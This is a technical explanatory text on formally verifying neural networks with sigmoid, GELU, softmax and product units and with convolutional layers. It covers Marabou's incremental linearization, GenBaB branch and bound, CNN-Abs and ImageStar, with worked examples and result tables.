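The oldest approach is to approximate the sigmoid with a piecewise-linear function, which a solver can handle by splitting cases. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella verified small sigmoid networks in 2010 by replacing the units with combinations of linear constraints and refining the constraints after a spurious counterexample. Kuper and colleagues put the limit of such early SMT-based work at fewer than ten neurons. In 2018 they also planned to use piecewise-linear approximations for Reluplex.

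Suppose a solver replaces the sigmoid on $[-8, 8]$ with 16 line segments of width 1 that join points on the curve at whole numbers. For segments of width $w$, the error is at most

$$\frac{w^2}{8}\,\max|\sigma''| = \frac{w^2}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{6\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.012\,w^2,$$

so here it is about 0.012.

That error can make a proof wrong. At $x = 1.5$, the approximation gives 0.806, while the sigmoid gives 0.818. A solver that treats the approximation as exact will return UNSAT when checking whether the output can reach 0.81 for some $x \le 1.5$, even though $x = 1.5$ is a counterexample.

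To be sound, the encoding must allow for the approximation error. If $h$ is the approximation, the constraint $y = h(x)$ becomes $h(x) - 0.012 \le y \le h(x) + 0.012$. The output can now reach 0.818 at $x = 1.5$, and the solver correctly answers SAT. (Half of this slack is unnecessary, because the segments lie below the curve for positive inputs and above it for negative ones.) An UNSAT answer is now a proof, but a SAT answer may be spurious, so someone has to check the input the solver returns by running it through the real network.

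The slack adds up across units. If the next layer sums 100 such outputs with weights of 1, an error of 0.012 in each can become an error of 1.2. Reducing the error per unit to 0.001 takes 56 equal segments, and reducing it to 0.0001 takes 176. Making the segments shorter where the curve bends most would cut the 56 segments to a little under 30. That is still a lot of phases for one unit, and a network that generates small greyscale images may have 784 sigmoid units in its last layer.

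Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, tried giving Marabou fine-grained piecewise-linear bounds for every sigmoid unit at the start. They found this much slower than starting with two lines per unit and adding more only when necessary.

### Adding lines where a counterexample requires them

Wu and colleagues instead adopted *incremental linearization*, a form of abstraction refinement. It starts with loose bounds on each sigmoid, and Marabou searches for a counterexample. If Marabou finds none, the property holds. If it finds one, the method adds a new bound to some of the sigmoid units whose values don't lie on the curve.

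Take the enclosure for inputs from 0 to 4 given above, and suppose Marabou returns a solution in which one unit has $x = 1$ and $y = 0.9$. The enclosure allows this point, but $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The slope of the sigmoid at 1 is $0.731 \times (1 - 0.731) = 0.197$, so the tangent gives the new bound

$$y \le 0.731 + 0.197\,(x - 1).$$

The curve bends downwards for all $x \ge 0$, so the bound is valid over the whole range. At $x = 1$, it lowers the upper limit from 0.93 to 0.731, which excludes the spurious point. The bound is a single linear inequality and adds no cases.

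It's harder if the input can range from −4 to 4. The same tangent passes below the curve for inputs under about −2.2, so it would exclude real values. The method then uses two line segments that meet on the curve at $x = 1$:

$$y \le 0.731 + 0.142\,(x - 1)\ \text{ for } x \le 1, \qquad y \le 0.731 + 0.197\,(x - 1)\ \text{ for } x > 1.$$

The first segment is close to the line between the curve's points at −4 and 1. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to separate a spurious point from an S-shaped curve, and they give formulas for the slopes. However, this bound has two phases, so Marabou may have to split on it. The bounds can also take the form of leaky ReLUs, so other verifiers that support that function could use the method.

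One bound is enough to exclude a counterexample, but adding only one per round would take many rounds. Wu and colleagues allow up to 30 new bounds in the first round and double the limit each round. This setting solved all ten handwritten-digit queries in a small test. Starting with a limit of 50 and multiplying it by 1.5 each round took fewer rounds on the solved queries but solved only seven, presumably because the extra phases slowed the search.

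Every bound is valid for the true sigmoid, so an UNSAT answer proves the property. A solution that satisfies every sigmoid is a real counterexample, although in practice this check needs a small numerical tolerance because $\sigma(x)$ is irrational for every rational $x$ except 0. The method is incomplete because it can keep adding bounds forever, as it would for the network above whose output is always zero.

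### What refinement achieved in Marabou

Wu and colleagues wanted to verify image classifiers against changes such as fog or shearing, which are hard to describe with a formula. They trained a second network, a *generator*, that takes an image and a short list of numbers and returns an altered image. They joined the generator to the classifier and asked whether the label stayed the same for every list of numbers within a distance $\delta$ of a central value. The generators had ReLUs in their hidden layers and one sigmoid per pixel value in the output layer, which came to 784 sigmoids for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

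For 100 images per pair of networks, they increased $\delta$ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed to settle the query within 20 minutes. These are the average values of $\delta$ proved for one pair of networks from each dataset:

| Method | Shearing, MNIST | Fog, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly bounds, no search | 0.104 | 0.219 |
| Marabou splits ReLUs, sigmoid enclosures stay fixed | 0.139 | 0.273 |
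| The same, with refinement of the sigmoids | 0.157 | 0.287 |

Across all ten pairs, splitting the ReLUs raised $\delta$ by 25% to 41%, and refining the sigmoids added a further 5% to 13%. Refinement increased the average time for the MNIST pair in the table from 8 seconds to 84, although those averages are for the largest $\delta$ that each method proved. Queries needed between 0.6 and 4.5 rounds of refinement on average.

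With refinement, Marabou could prove robustness to some image changes much more often than to others. For one MNIST classifier, it proved 89 of 100 images robust to changes in brightness at $\delta = 0.5$. For shearing, it proved 76 robust at $\delta = 0.1$ but only 4 at $\delta = 0.2$.

A second experiment used networks with sigmoids in every hidden layer and the usual limit on the change to each pixel. Refinement started from PRIMA's joint bounds and increased the number of images proved robust from 52 to 65 on one network and from 57 to 96 on another. At least four of the 96 proofs on the second network must be wrong, because Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, attacked the same benchmark and found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images. The method is sound in theory, which suggests a fault in the implementation,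 the arithmetic or the experimental setup.

Marabou 2.0 includes incremental linearization as a separate solving mode for sigmoid and tanh, so descriptions of Marabou as a tool only for piecewise-linear networks are out of date. Wu and colleagues write in *Marabou 2.0* that the mode does not yet cover other curved functions but could be extended to them.

### Splitting the range of a curved function

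A third option is to split the input range of a sigmoid unit, much as a solver splits a ReLU, and calculate a new enclosure for each part. For inputs from 0 to 4, the line joining the ends of the curve is at most 0.141 below it. If the solver splits the range at 2 and uses a separate line for each part, the largest gap falls to 0.041, although neither enclosure is exact.

This is *branch and bound*, and GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, applies it to curved functions in general. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors. GenBaB works as follows:

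1. It rewrites the property so that a single output must be positive for every permitted input.
2. It propagates linear bounds backwards through the network to get a lower limit on this output. If the limit is positive, the property holds.
3. Otherwise it chooses a unit whose value feeds into a curved function or a ReLU, and a point $p$ within that unit's range $[l, u]$.
4. It creates two sub-queries, one with the range $[l, p]$ and the other with $[p, u]$, and calculates a new lower limit for each. The new ranges also enter the calculation as constraints.
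5. It discards each sub-query with a positive limit and continues splitting the others until none are left or time runs out.

For a ReLU, the only sensible place to split is zero. For a sigmoid, the choice of $p$ matters. In the example above, splitting at 1.75 instead of 2 reduces the largest gap from 0.041 to 0.030, because the curve bends more towards the left of the range. GenBaB measures looseness by area instead of by the largest gap. It chooses the $p$ that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines in the two parts:

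$$\int_l^p \bigl(\text{upper}_1(x) - \text{lower}_1(x)\bigr)\,dx + \int_p^u \bigl(\text{upper}_2(x) - \text{lower}_2(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

It solves this problem in advance for every range within $[-5, 5]$, in steps of 0.01, and stores the results in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid, and the solver can reuse it for every query on the same network.

GenBaB chooses which unit to split by estimating how much each split would raise the lower bound on the output, since testing every candidate in full would take too long. During the first pass through the network, it stores linear bounds that express each unit directly in terms of the network's inputs. To estimate a split's effect, it calculates the new enclosure for each half of the unit's range, updates the output bound, and uses the stored bounds to write the result directly in terms of the inputs. BaBSR, an older rule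 for ReLU networks, saves time by discarding some of the linear terms instead.

The rule for choosing which unit to split made a large difference. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 units, GenBaB proved 34 of 100 queries when it used a version of the older rule and split each range in the middle. It proved 57 with the new rule, and 58 when it also used the precalculated splitting points. The splitting points helped more with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, where they raised the total from 74 to 82.

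GenBaB's UNSAT answers are proofs, barring rounding errors, because it discards a sub-query only when a valid bound rules out a violation. Like incremental linearization, it isn't complete for curved functions. But if a property holds with some margin, fine enough splits can in principle prove it.

### How well splitting works

On four of the sigmoid networks for MNIST, the methods proved these numbers of images robust, out of 100:

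| Network | Images that survived the attack | PRIMA | Marabou with refinement | α,β-CROWN without splits | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 93 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 71 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 99 | 73 | 75 | 81 | 83 |
| 9 layers of 100 | 92 | 56 | 96 (not valid) | 62 | 62 |
| Small convolutional | 97 | 51 | 63 | 84 | 92 |

If we leave out the disputed result, GenBaB does best on every network. The comparison with Marabou can't by itself show whether splitting works better than refinement, because Marabou ran on CPUs with a different time limit, and α,β-CROWN's initial bounds were already better than Marabou's final result on two of the networks. Splitting didn't help at all on the nine-layer network. Shi and colleagues attribute this to very loose initial bounds on the remaining queries, possibly because these networks weren't trained to be robust.

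The next experiments used CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Shi and colleagues removed queries that were easy to prove or where an attack succeeded. Some of the networks were small *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches and use softmax to compute how much each patch influences the others. The transformers also contain ReLUs, so the researchers could test splitting on ReLUs alone.

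| Network | Queries | No splits | ReLU splits only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 28 | – | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 16 | – | 24 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 25 | – | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 100 | 6 | – | 10 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | – | 60 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | – | 82 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
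| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting roughly doubled the number of proofs for small sigmoid and tanh networks, but helped less on wider and deeper ones. In the transformer results, which look even stronger, nearly all the improvement came from splitting ReLUs, as in the Marabou experiments with image generators. Splits on curved functions account for only one or two of the extra proofs on each transformer network.

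Splitting on curved functions also gave modest gains on *LSTMs*, which are sequence-processing networks that combine sigmoid, tanh and multiplication. It raised the number of proofs from 16 to 20 out of 100 on one LSTM for CIFAR-10, and from 9 to 14 on another.

### GELU and SiLU

GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. It is close to the input itself for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between, it dips to about −0.17, so unlike the ReLU and the sigmoid, it sometimes decreases as its input grows. This rules out the shortcut of moving max pooling in front of the activation function.

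If the input range includes both negative and positive values, Shi and colleagues use the line joining the ends of the curve as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound. Several tangents are valid, so the solver adjusts the point of contact to get the best bound on the network's output. If all inputs have the same sign, the curve has at most one inflection point, so the solver can treat it like a sigmoid. Besides the fully connected networks in the table, they tested a convolutional network with skip connections and GELU units. Splitting raised the number of proofs for that network from 24 to 74.

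SiLU, a similar function, is $x\,\sigma(x)$. A solver without a dedicated enclosure for it can encode it as a sigmoid followed by a product, but the bound is looser. Shi and colleagues did not test it.

### Products of two variables

LSTMs and transformers multiply variables by each other, not only by constants. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ can't be negative, and multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound on $xy$. The other corners of the box give one more lower bound and two upper bounds:

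$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,$$
$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

If both variables lie between 0 and 1, these constraints require $xy$ to be at least 0 and at least $x + y - 1$, and at most $x$ and at most $y$. At $x = y = \tfrac12$, they allow anything from 0 to ½, while the true product is ¼. Splitting the range of $x$ at ½ halves the largest gap between the bounds, from ½ to ¼. As with the sigmoid, further splits keep reducing the gap but never remove it.

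Since bound propagation needs a single bound on each side, GenBaB mixes the two lower bounds in proportions $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, and does the same with the upper bounds. Any such mixture is a valid bound, so the solver can adjust $\alpha$ to suit the property. GenBaB's table of splitting points for products takes up 800 megabytes, even with coarser steps of 0.1, because each entry depends on the ranges of two variables. The table for a function of one variable takes up 4 megabytes.

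Products also appear outside the network in some applications. One benchmark checks whether a network's plan for a power grid respects physical limits, which involve sines, squares and products. GenBaB proved all 22 queries for which an attack found no counterexample, compared with 16 without splits and 21 with splits on ReLUs alone.

### Softmax

For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, softmax returns

$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_1} + \dots + e^{x_n}}.$$

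Many classifiers use softmax only as their last step. If the property concerns the predicted label, the verifier can leave softmax out, since the highest score becomes the highest probability. With two classes, a verifier can also handle a threshold on a probability exactly, because $s_1 \ge 0.9$ is equivalent to the linear constraint $x_1 - x_2 \ge \ln 9 \approx 2.2$ on the scores. With more classes, such a threshold is no longer a single linear constraint.

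Transformers use softmax inside the network, where leaving it out would change the function the network computes. Its outputs are used to weight other values that also depend on the input, so each softmax is followed by products of variables.

A solver can split softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division and bound each step separately, but this can give very poor bounds. Suppose there are two scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. The numerator of the first probability, $s_1$, is at most $e$, and the denominator is at least $2e^{-1}$, so simple interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $e^2/2 \approx 3.7$, although a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is loose because it uses $x_1 = 1$ in the numerator and $x_1 = -1$ in the denominator. Dividing both by $e^{x_1}$ first gives $s_1 = 1/(1 + e^{x_2 - x_1}) = \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$, which is at most $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$.

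A dedicated enclosure for the whole function can avoid such errors. Dennis Wei and colleagues developed one in 2023, and Shi and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN on three small networks with a single layer of the softmax mechanism used in transformers. There were 500 MNIST images per network:

| Network | Dedicated softmax bounds | α,β-CROWN without splits | GenBaB | Images that survived the attack |
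|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the largest network, the dedicated bounds were better than α,β-CROWN's initial bounds, but α,β-CROWN did better than the dedicated bounds once it used splitting. More than half of the images on which the attack failed still remained unproven. Combining dedicated softmax bounds with splitting seems an obvious next step, but this experiment did not test it.

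In *Marabou 2.0*, softmax and products have only a fixed relaxation. An UNSAT answer is still a proof, and Marabou can split any ReLUs in the network. But if every piecewise-linear unit has a fixed phase and the remaining solution doesn't match the real softmax, Marabou has no way to tighten the relaxation. Refinement solves this problem for sigmoid and tanh.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines piecewise-linear approximation with splitting. It deals with networks that control physical systems, whose equations of motion may contain curved functions of several variables. The method encloses each such function between two surfaces made of flat pieces. Earlier tools gave all these pieces to a mixed-integer solver, which was too slow for large networks.

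The new method, CLIPPER, starts with a single linear bound on each side and uses the finer pieces only where needed. Take the sigmoid on $[0, 2]$, with lower segments through the points (0, 0.5), (1, 0.731) and (2, 0.881). For a line with slope 0.19, CLIPPER subtracts $0.19x$ from the height of each point, which gives 0.5, 0.541 and 0.501. The smallest of these is the highest intercept that keeps the line from rising above any of the points, so the bound is $0.5 + 0.19x$. If this is too loose, CLIPPER splits the range at 1, and each half can then use a line that matches its segment exactly. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the bound is valid for any slope, so the solver can adjust the slope to suit the property being verified.

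CLIPPER can enclose a function of several variables as a whole, which avoids some of the errors that arise from breaking the function into steps. But it relies on a grid of points that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten points per variable, a softmax over six scores would need a million points, so CLIPPER suits equations of motion with few variables better than transformers.

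Other tools are also still complete only for piecewise-linear networks. The verifier PyRAT has enclosures for sigmoid and softmax, but its developers describe it as complete only for ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

α,β-CROWN, with GenBaB among its components, won the following year's competition, whose benchmarks give an idea of the networks that researchers now use as tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark from Marabou's developers that joins an image generator with sigmoids to a digit classifier, as in the experiments on shearing. Another benchmark consists of two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of a standard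 one. The benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers to two or three and replaced *layer normalisation*, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step once training is over. The two transformers classify only about 60% of the test images correctly, and the queries allow each pixel to change by just 1/255 of its range.

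## How is a convolutional layer given to a solver, and what does it cost?

A convolution is already linear, so a solver needs no phases or relaxation for it, as it does for max pooling or the sigmoid. The usual method is to *unroll* the layer, which means writing a separate equation for each output value. With four inputs, no bias and the kernel (1, −1), the equations are

$$y_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2 - x_3, \qquad y_3 = x_3 - x_4.$$

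A fully connected layer would have the same equations if half of its weights were zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \\ y_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \\ x_4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unrolling is exact, so a solver that is sound and complete for fully connected networks remains sound and complete. However, unrolling makes the encoding larger. The layer has two weights, but the equations have six non-zero coefficients because each output needs its own copy of the kernel. Ostrovsky and colleagues point out that most verifiers translate convolutional networks this way, and that the translation alone can greatly increase the number of constraints.

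### The numbers for VGG-16

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is a 224×224 colour image, or 150,528 numbers. It has 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels, five max pooling layers with 2×2 windows, and three fully connected layers.

The first layer has 64 kernels. Each covers 3×3 pixels in three colour channels and has 27 weights and a bias, so the layer has 64 × 28 = 1,792 parameters. The master's thesis *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) gives the same figure. A border of zeros keeps the output grid at 224×224, so the layer has 64 × 224 × 224 = 3,211,264 outputs. Unrolling the layer produces 3.2 million equations with about 86 million coefficients.

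The same calculation for the rest of the network gives these totals:

| Part of VGG-16 | ReLUs | Max pooling outputs | Parameters | Coefficients after unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 224×224, 64 channels | 6,422,528 | 802,816 | 38,720 | 1.92 billion |
| 2 layers, 112×112, 128 channels | 3,211,264 | 401,408 | 221,440 | 2.74 billion |
| 3 layers, 56×56, 256 channels | 2,408,448 | 200,704 | 1,475,328 | 4.51 billion |
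| 3 layers, 28×28, 512 channels | 1,204,224 | 100,352 | 5,899,776 | 4.41 billion |
| 3 layers, 14×14, 512 channels | 301,056 | 25,088 | 7,079,424 | 1.26 billion |
| Fully connected layers | 8,192 | – | 123,642,856 | 0.12 billion |
| Total | 13,555,712 | 1,530,368 | 138,357,544 | 15.0 billion |

The convolutional layers hold only about a tenth of the parameters but account for more than 99% of the coefficients, because unrolling copies each of their weights about a thousand times on average. At eight bytes each, the coefficients alone would take up 120 gigabytes, which a large server could store. The solver would need more memory to record which variable each coefficient belongs to.

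The number of possible case splits is a worse problem. Reluplex could take hours on an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, and VGG-16 has about 45,000 times as many. If the solver also converts max pooling to ReLUs, each 2×2 window needs three more, which adds 4,591,104. Moving the pooling ahead of the ReLUs, where the two are adjacent, removes three ReLUs per window, so making both changes brings the total back to 13,555,712.

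### What this does to a simplex solver

Each weighted sum takes up one row of a simplex tableau, so VGG-16 needs about 13.6 million rows. Marabou 2.0 also adds equations for case splits, one for each ReLU and one for each input to a pooling window, which would bring the total to about 33 million.

Most of the possible entries in these rows are zero, and it is essential that a solver store only the non-zero ones. As a full matrix, the first layer of VGG-16 would have 3,211,264 rows and 150,528 columns, or 483 billion entries, of which fewer than 0.02% are non-zero.

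Pivoting gradually destroys this sparsity. When two variables swap places, the solver substitutes the rearranged equation into every other row that contains the newly basic variable. In the small example above, swapping $y_1$ with $x_2$ gives

$$x_2 = x_1 - y_1, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - y_1 - x_3.$$

Swapping $y_2$ with $x_3$ then gives

$$x_3 = x_1 - y_1 - y_2, \qquad y_3 = x_1 - y_1 - y_2 - x_4.$$

The row for $y_3$ has grown from two terms to four, and with a longer input, each further pivot of this kind would add another term to the next row. Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex can need millions of pivots on a large network. To reduce the effect of this growth, linear programming packages keep the original sparse equations and reconstruct only the rows they need, but those rows can still be long.

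Early versions of Marabou needed further memory for case splits because they saved the entire tableau at each split to return to it later. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou 2.0 no longer needs to save it, because a split changes only bounds. The preprocessor also removes variables with a constant value, which helps if a query lets only part of an image change.

Bound propagation doesn't need the unrolled equations. The lower limits of the outputs are the bias plus two convolutions, one of the positive weights with the inputs' lower limits and one of the negative weights with their upper limits. For example, if the inputs 3, 5, 5 and 2 can each change by up to 0.1, the kernel (1, −1) gives outputs of −2, 0 and 3, which can each change by up to 0.2. Verifiers based on bound propagation can use the fast convolution routines of graphics processors for these calculations. According to Kaulen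 and colleagues, α,β-CROWN supports convolution, pooling and residual connections in this way.

Sparsity also makes bounds easier to compute for early layers. Simonyan and Zisserman note that each output of two successive 3×3 convolutions depends on a 5×5 patch of the input. A unit in the second layer of VGG-16 therefore depends on at most 576 first-layer ReLUs and 75 of the 150,528 input values. A linear program that bounds this unit can leave out all other ReLUs and inputs.

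### Batch normalisation, average pooling and residual connections

*Batch normalisation* shifts and rescales each channel. After training, all its constants are fixed, so it computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

If $x$ comes directly from a convolution, the solver can fold the normalisation into that layer without adding variables. It multiplies every kernel weight by $s = \gamma / \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ and replaces the bias $c$ with $s(c - \mu) + \beta$. For example, if the kernel is (1, −1) with no bias, and $\mu = 1$, $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon} = 2$, $\gamma = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, then the new kernel is (1.5, −1.5) and the new bias is −1. If an activation function separates the two layers, the solver can usually fold the normalisation into the next linear layer instead, again without adding variables.

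Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights. For a 2×2 window, the equation has four coefficients of ¼, so inputs of 1, 1, 5 and 6 give 3.25.

A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer, $y = x + F(x)$. This adds only one term to a linear equation, but it complicates bound propagation because $x$ and $F(x)$ are related. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $F(x) = -x$, then $y$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. Substituting linear expressions backwards avoids this error, provided the verifier has a description of how the layers connect. Marabou can derive the connections from the constraints alone. Wu and colleagues used this feature on Decima, a network that schedules computing jobs, after encoding it by hand as a list of constraints.

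### Verifying only the fully connected part

*Conv-Reluplex*, which Xu and colleagues first published in 2021, leaves the convolutional layers out of the search. It runs an image through the convolution and pooling layers and stores the outputs, called *features*. Reluplex then checks whether changing each feature by up to $\delta$ can alter the label. If it finds a counterexample, the framework works backwards from the altered features to an image.

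To reverse max pooling, the published rule lowers every value in a window that exceeds the new maximum to that maximum. If a window holds 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the counterexample has a pooled value of 4, the window becomes 1, 1, 4 and 4. But the rule never raises a value. If the counterexample has a pooled value of 7, the window's maximum stays at 6 and does not match the counterexample.

The framework reverses a convolution followed by a ReLU by solving a linear program for the pixels. The convolution must reproduce each positive feature exactly and give zero or less wherever the feature is zero. Pixels must lie between 0 and 1. If the linear program has no solution, the framework discards the counterexample as spurious.

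Xu and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 94.98% accuracy. For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no counterexample at $\delta = 0.2$. At 0.3 the network could mistake the features for a 5, and at 0.5 for a 5 or an 8. They also generated 200 images for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6 and retrained the network on half of them. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

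The method is useful for generating training images, but it doesn't prove local robustness, because $\delta$ bounds the change in features rather than in pixels. The UNSAT result at 0.2 doesn't establish how small a pixel change can move some feature by more than 0.2. The generated images may also be far from the original, since the linear program only requires pixel values to be valid.

### Cutting the network and keeping bounds

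CNN-Abs, the 2022 verifier by Ostrovsky and colleagues, also cuts the network near the start of the fully connected part. But it first calculates which feature values the permitted pixel changes could produce. It uses abstraction refinement:

1. It finds the deepest convolutional or pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it.
2. It computes a lower and upper limit for every unit in that layer, using linear programs that include its tighter bounds for max.
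3. It deletes all connections into the layer, treats the units as inputs with those limits, and removes every earlier unit that no longer affects the output.
4. It passes the smaller network to an ordinary verifier. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds for the original network.
5. If the answer is SAT, it takes the pixel values from the solution and runs them through the original network. If they violate the property there, they are a real counterexample.
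6. If the counterexample is spurious, it restores some of the deleted connections and the earlier units they need, then returns to step 4.

An UNSAT answer carries over to the original network because the smaller network allows every computation the original can perform. It also allows others, so a SAT answer may not carry over. Suppose $y = x - h$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the original network always computes $h = x$, so $y$ is always 0. After the cut, $h$ can take any value from −1 to 1 regardless of $x$, so $y$ can be anywhere from −2 to 2. The verifier can still rule out $y \ge 5$, but for $y \ge 1$ it might return $x = 1$ and $h = -1$, which the original network can't produce.

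CNN-Abs is sound and complete if the verifier answers every sub-query correctly and the refinement eventually restores the whole network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues later proposed checkable proofs for this kind of reasoning, with one proof for the abstract network and another for the soundness of the abstraction.

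The smallest network in the experiments, network A, has 860 ReLUs and 205 pooling units. Cutting it at the last pooling layer leaves 40 ReLUs and no pooling units. Restoring one unit in that layer brings back only the units that feed it: four ReLUs from the second convolution, nine pooling units, and 36 ReLUs from the first convolution. In a fully connected network, the restored unit would need every unit in the layer before it, so Ostrovsky and colleagues expect little benefit there.

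### What CNN-Abs gained

Ostrovsky and colleagues trained three networks on handwritten digits and used Marabou as the verifier. By their count, the networks have 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, which includes the 784 pixels and counts the input and output of each ReLU separately. For each combination of 100 images, three networks and three values of $\delta$, they asked whether the network could be made to prefer its second choice of label. They ran all 900 queries with both CNN-Abs and plain Marabou, allowing one hour per query.

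The last three columns show how many of the 100 queries each method solved, with plain Marabou first and CNN-Abs second:

| Network | ReLUs | Accuracy | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 0.02$ | $\delta = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 860 | 93.7% | 100, 100 | 87, 94 | 71, 87 |
| B | 1,680 | 96.2% | 96, 97 | 51, 67 | 9, 22 |
| C | 1,712 | 86.6% | 76, 79 | 15, 22 | 1, 5 |

In total, CNN-Abs solved 573 queries, about 13% more than the 506 solved by plain Marabou. On queries that both solved, CNN-Abs's average running time was 84.3% of Marabou's, and its median running time was 75.4% of Marabou's. These gains are modest, and both methods solved few queries on the two larger networks at $\delta = 0.03$. An UNSAT answer in these experiments rules out only one rival label.

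Almost all the improvement came from UNSAT queries, which account for 61 of the 67 additional solutions. The stage at which CNN-Abs reached its answer helps to explain why:

| Answer | While computing bounds | With the whole layer cut | After restoring some units | On the full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | 147 | 349 | 17 | 13 |
| SAT | 0 | 9 | 5 | 33 |

CNN-Abs reached 94% of its UNSAT answers without restoring any units, but most SAT answers required the full network. One likely reason is that cutting the whole layer disconnects the pixels from the output. The verifier can then choose any permitted image, and that image violates the property in the original network only by chance.

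Gradual refinement contributed little, since only 22 of the 573 answers came from a partly restored network. The order in which CNN-Abs restored units also made little difference. In a separate test on 100 queries, restoring units at random solved 73, while the best of five scoring rules, which favours units with high average values on images of the same class, solved 77.

Gradual refinement would be even less useful on VGG-16. Cutting at the last pooling layer would leave only the 8,192 ReLUs of the fully connected part. But a unit at the centre of that pooling layer depends on a patch of 212×212 pixels, almost the whole image, so restoring it would bring back about 10.4 million of the 13.6 million ReLUs. The method would therefore have to succeed with the initial bounds. These pass through 13 convolutional layers and would be loose unless the permitted changes were very small.

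### Following a set of images through the layers

*ImageStar* takes a different approach. It represents all the permitted images together and calculates what each layer does to the whole set, instead of searching for a counterexample among equations. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, describe a set of images as

$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m,$$

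where $c$ is a central image, the *generators* $v_i$ are images that describe possible changes, and linear inequalities limit the numbers $\alpha_i$.

To pass the set through a convolution, the verifier applies the layer to $c$ as usual and to each $v_i$ without the bias. Suppose $c$ is (3, 5, 5, 2) and only the second value can change, so there is one generator, (0, 1, 0, 0), with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2. The kernel (1, −1) turns $c$ into (−2, 0, 3) and the generator into (−1, 1, 0), so the outputs are $-2 - \alpha$, $\alpha$ and 3. The result is exact, and the verifier never unrolls the layer. Fully connected layers, average pooling and batch normalisation work the same way.

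Max pooling can still force a split. In an example from the same paper, a window holds $4 + \alpha$, 3, 2 and 0. The maximum is $4 + \alpha$ if $\alpha \ge -1$ and 3 otherwise, so exact analysis continues with one set for each case. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of such windows. The alternative is to keep one set and add a variable $\beta$ for the maximum, with $\beta \ge 4 + \alpha$, $\beta \ge 3$ and $\beta \le 6$. This is a linear relaxation with a constant upper bound, as in DeepPoly.

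Deciding which inputs could be the maximum also takes time. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per linear program, finding the exact range of every value in a 224×224 layer with 32 channels would take about 10 hours. So they eliminate most candidates with quick estimates and use linear programs only for the rest.

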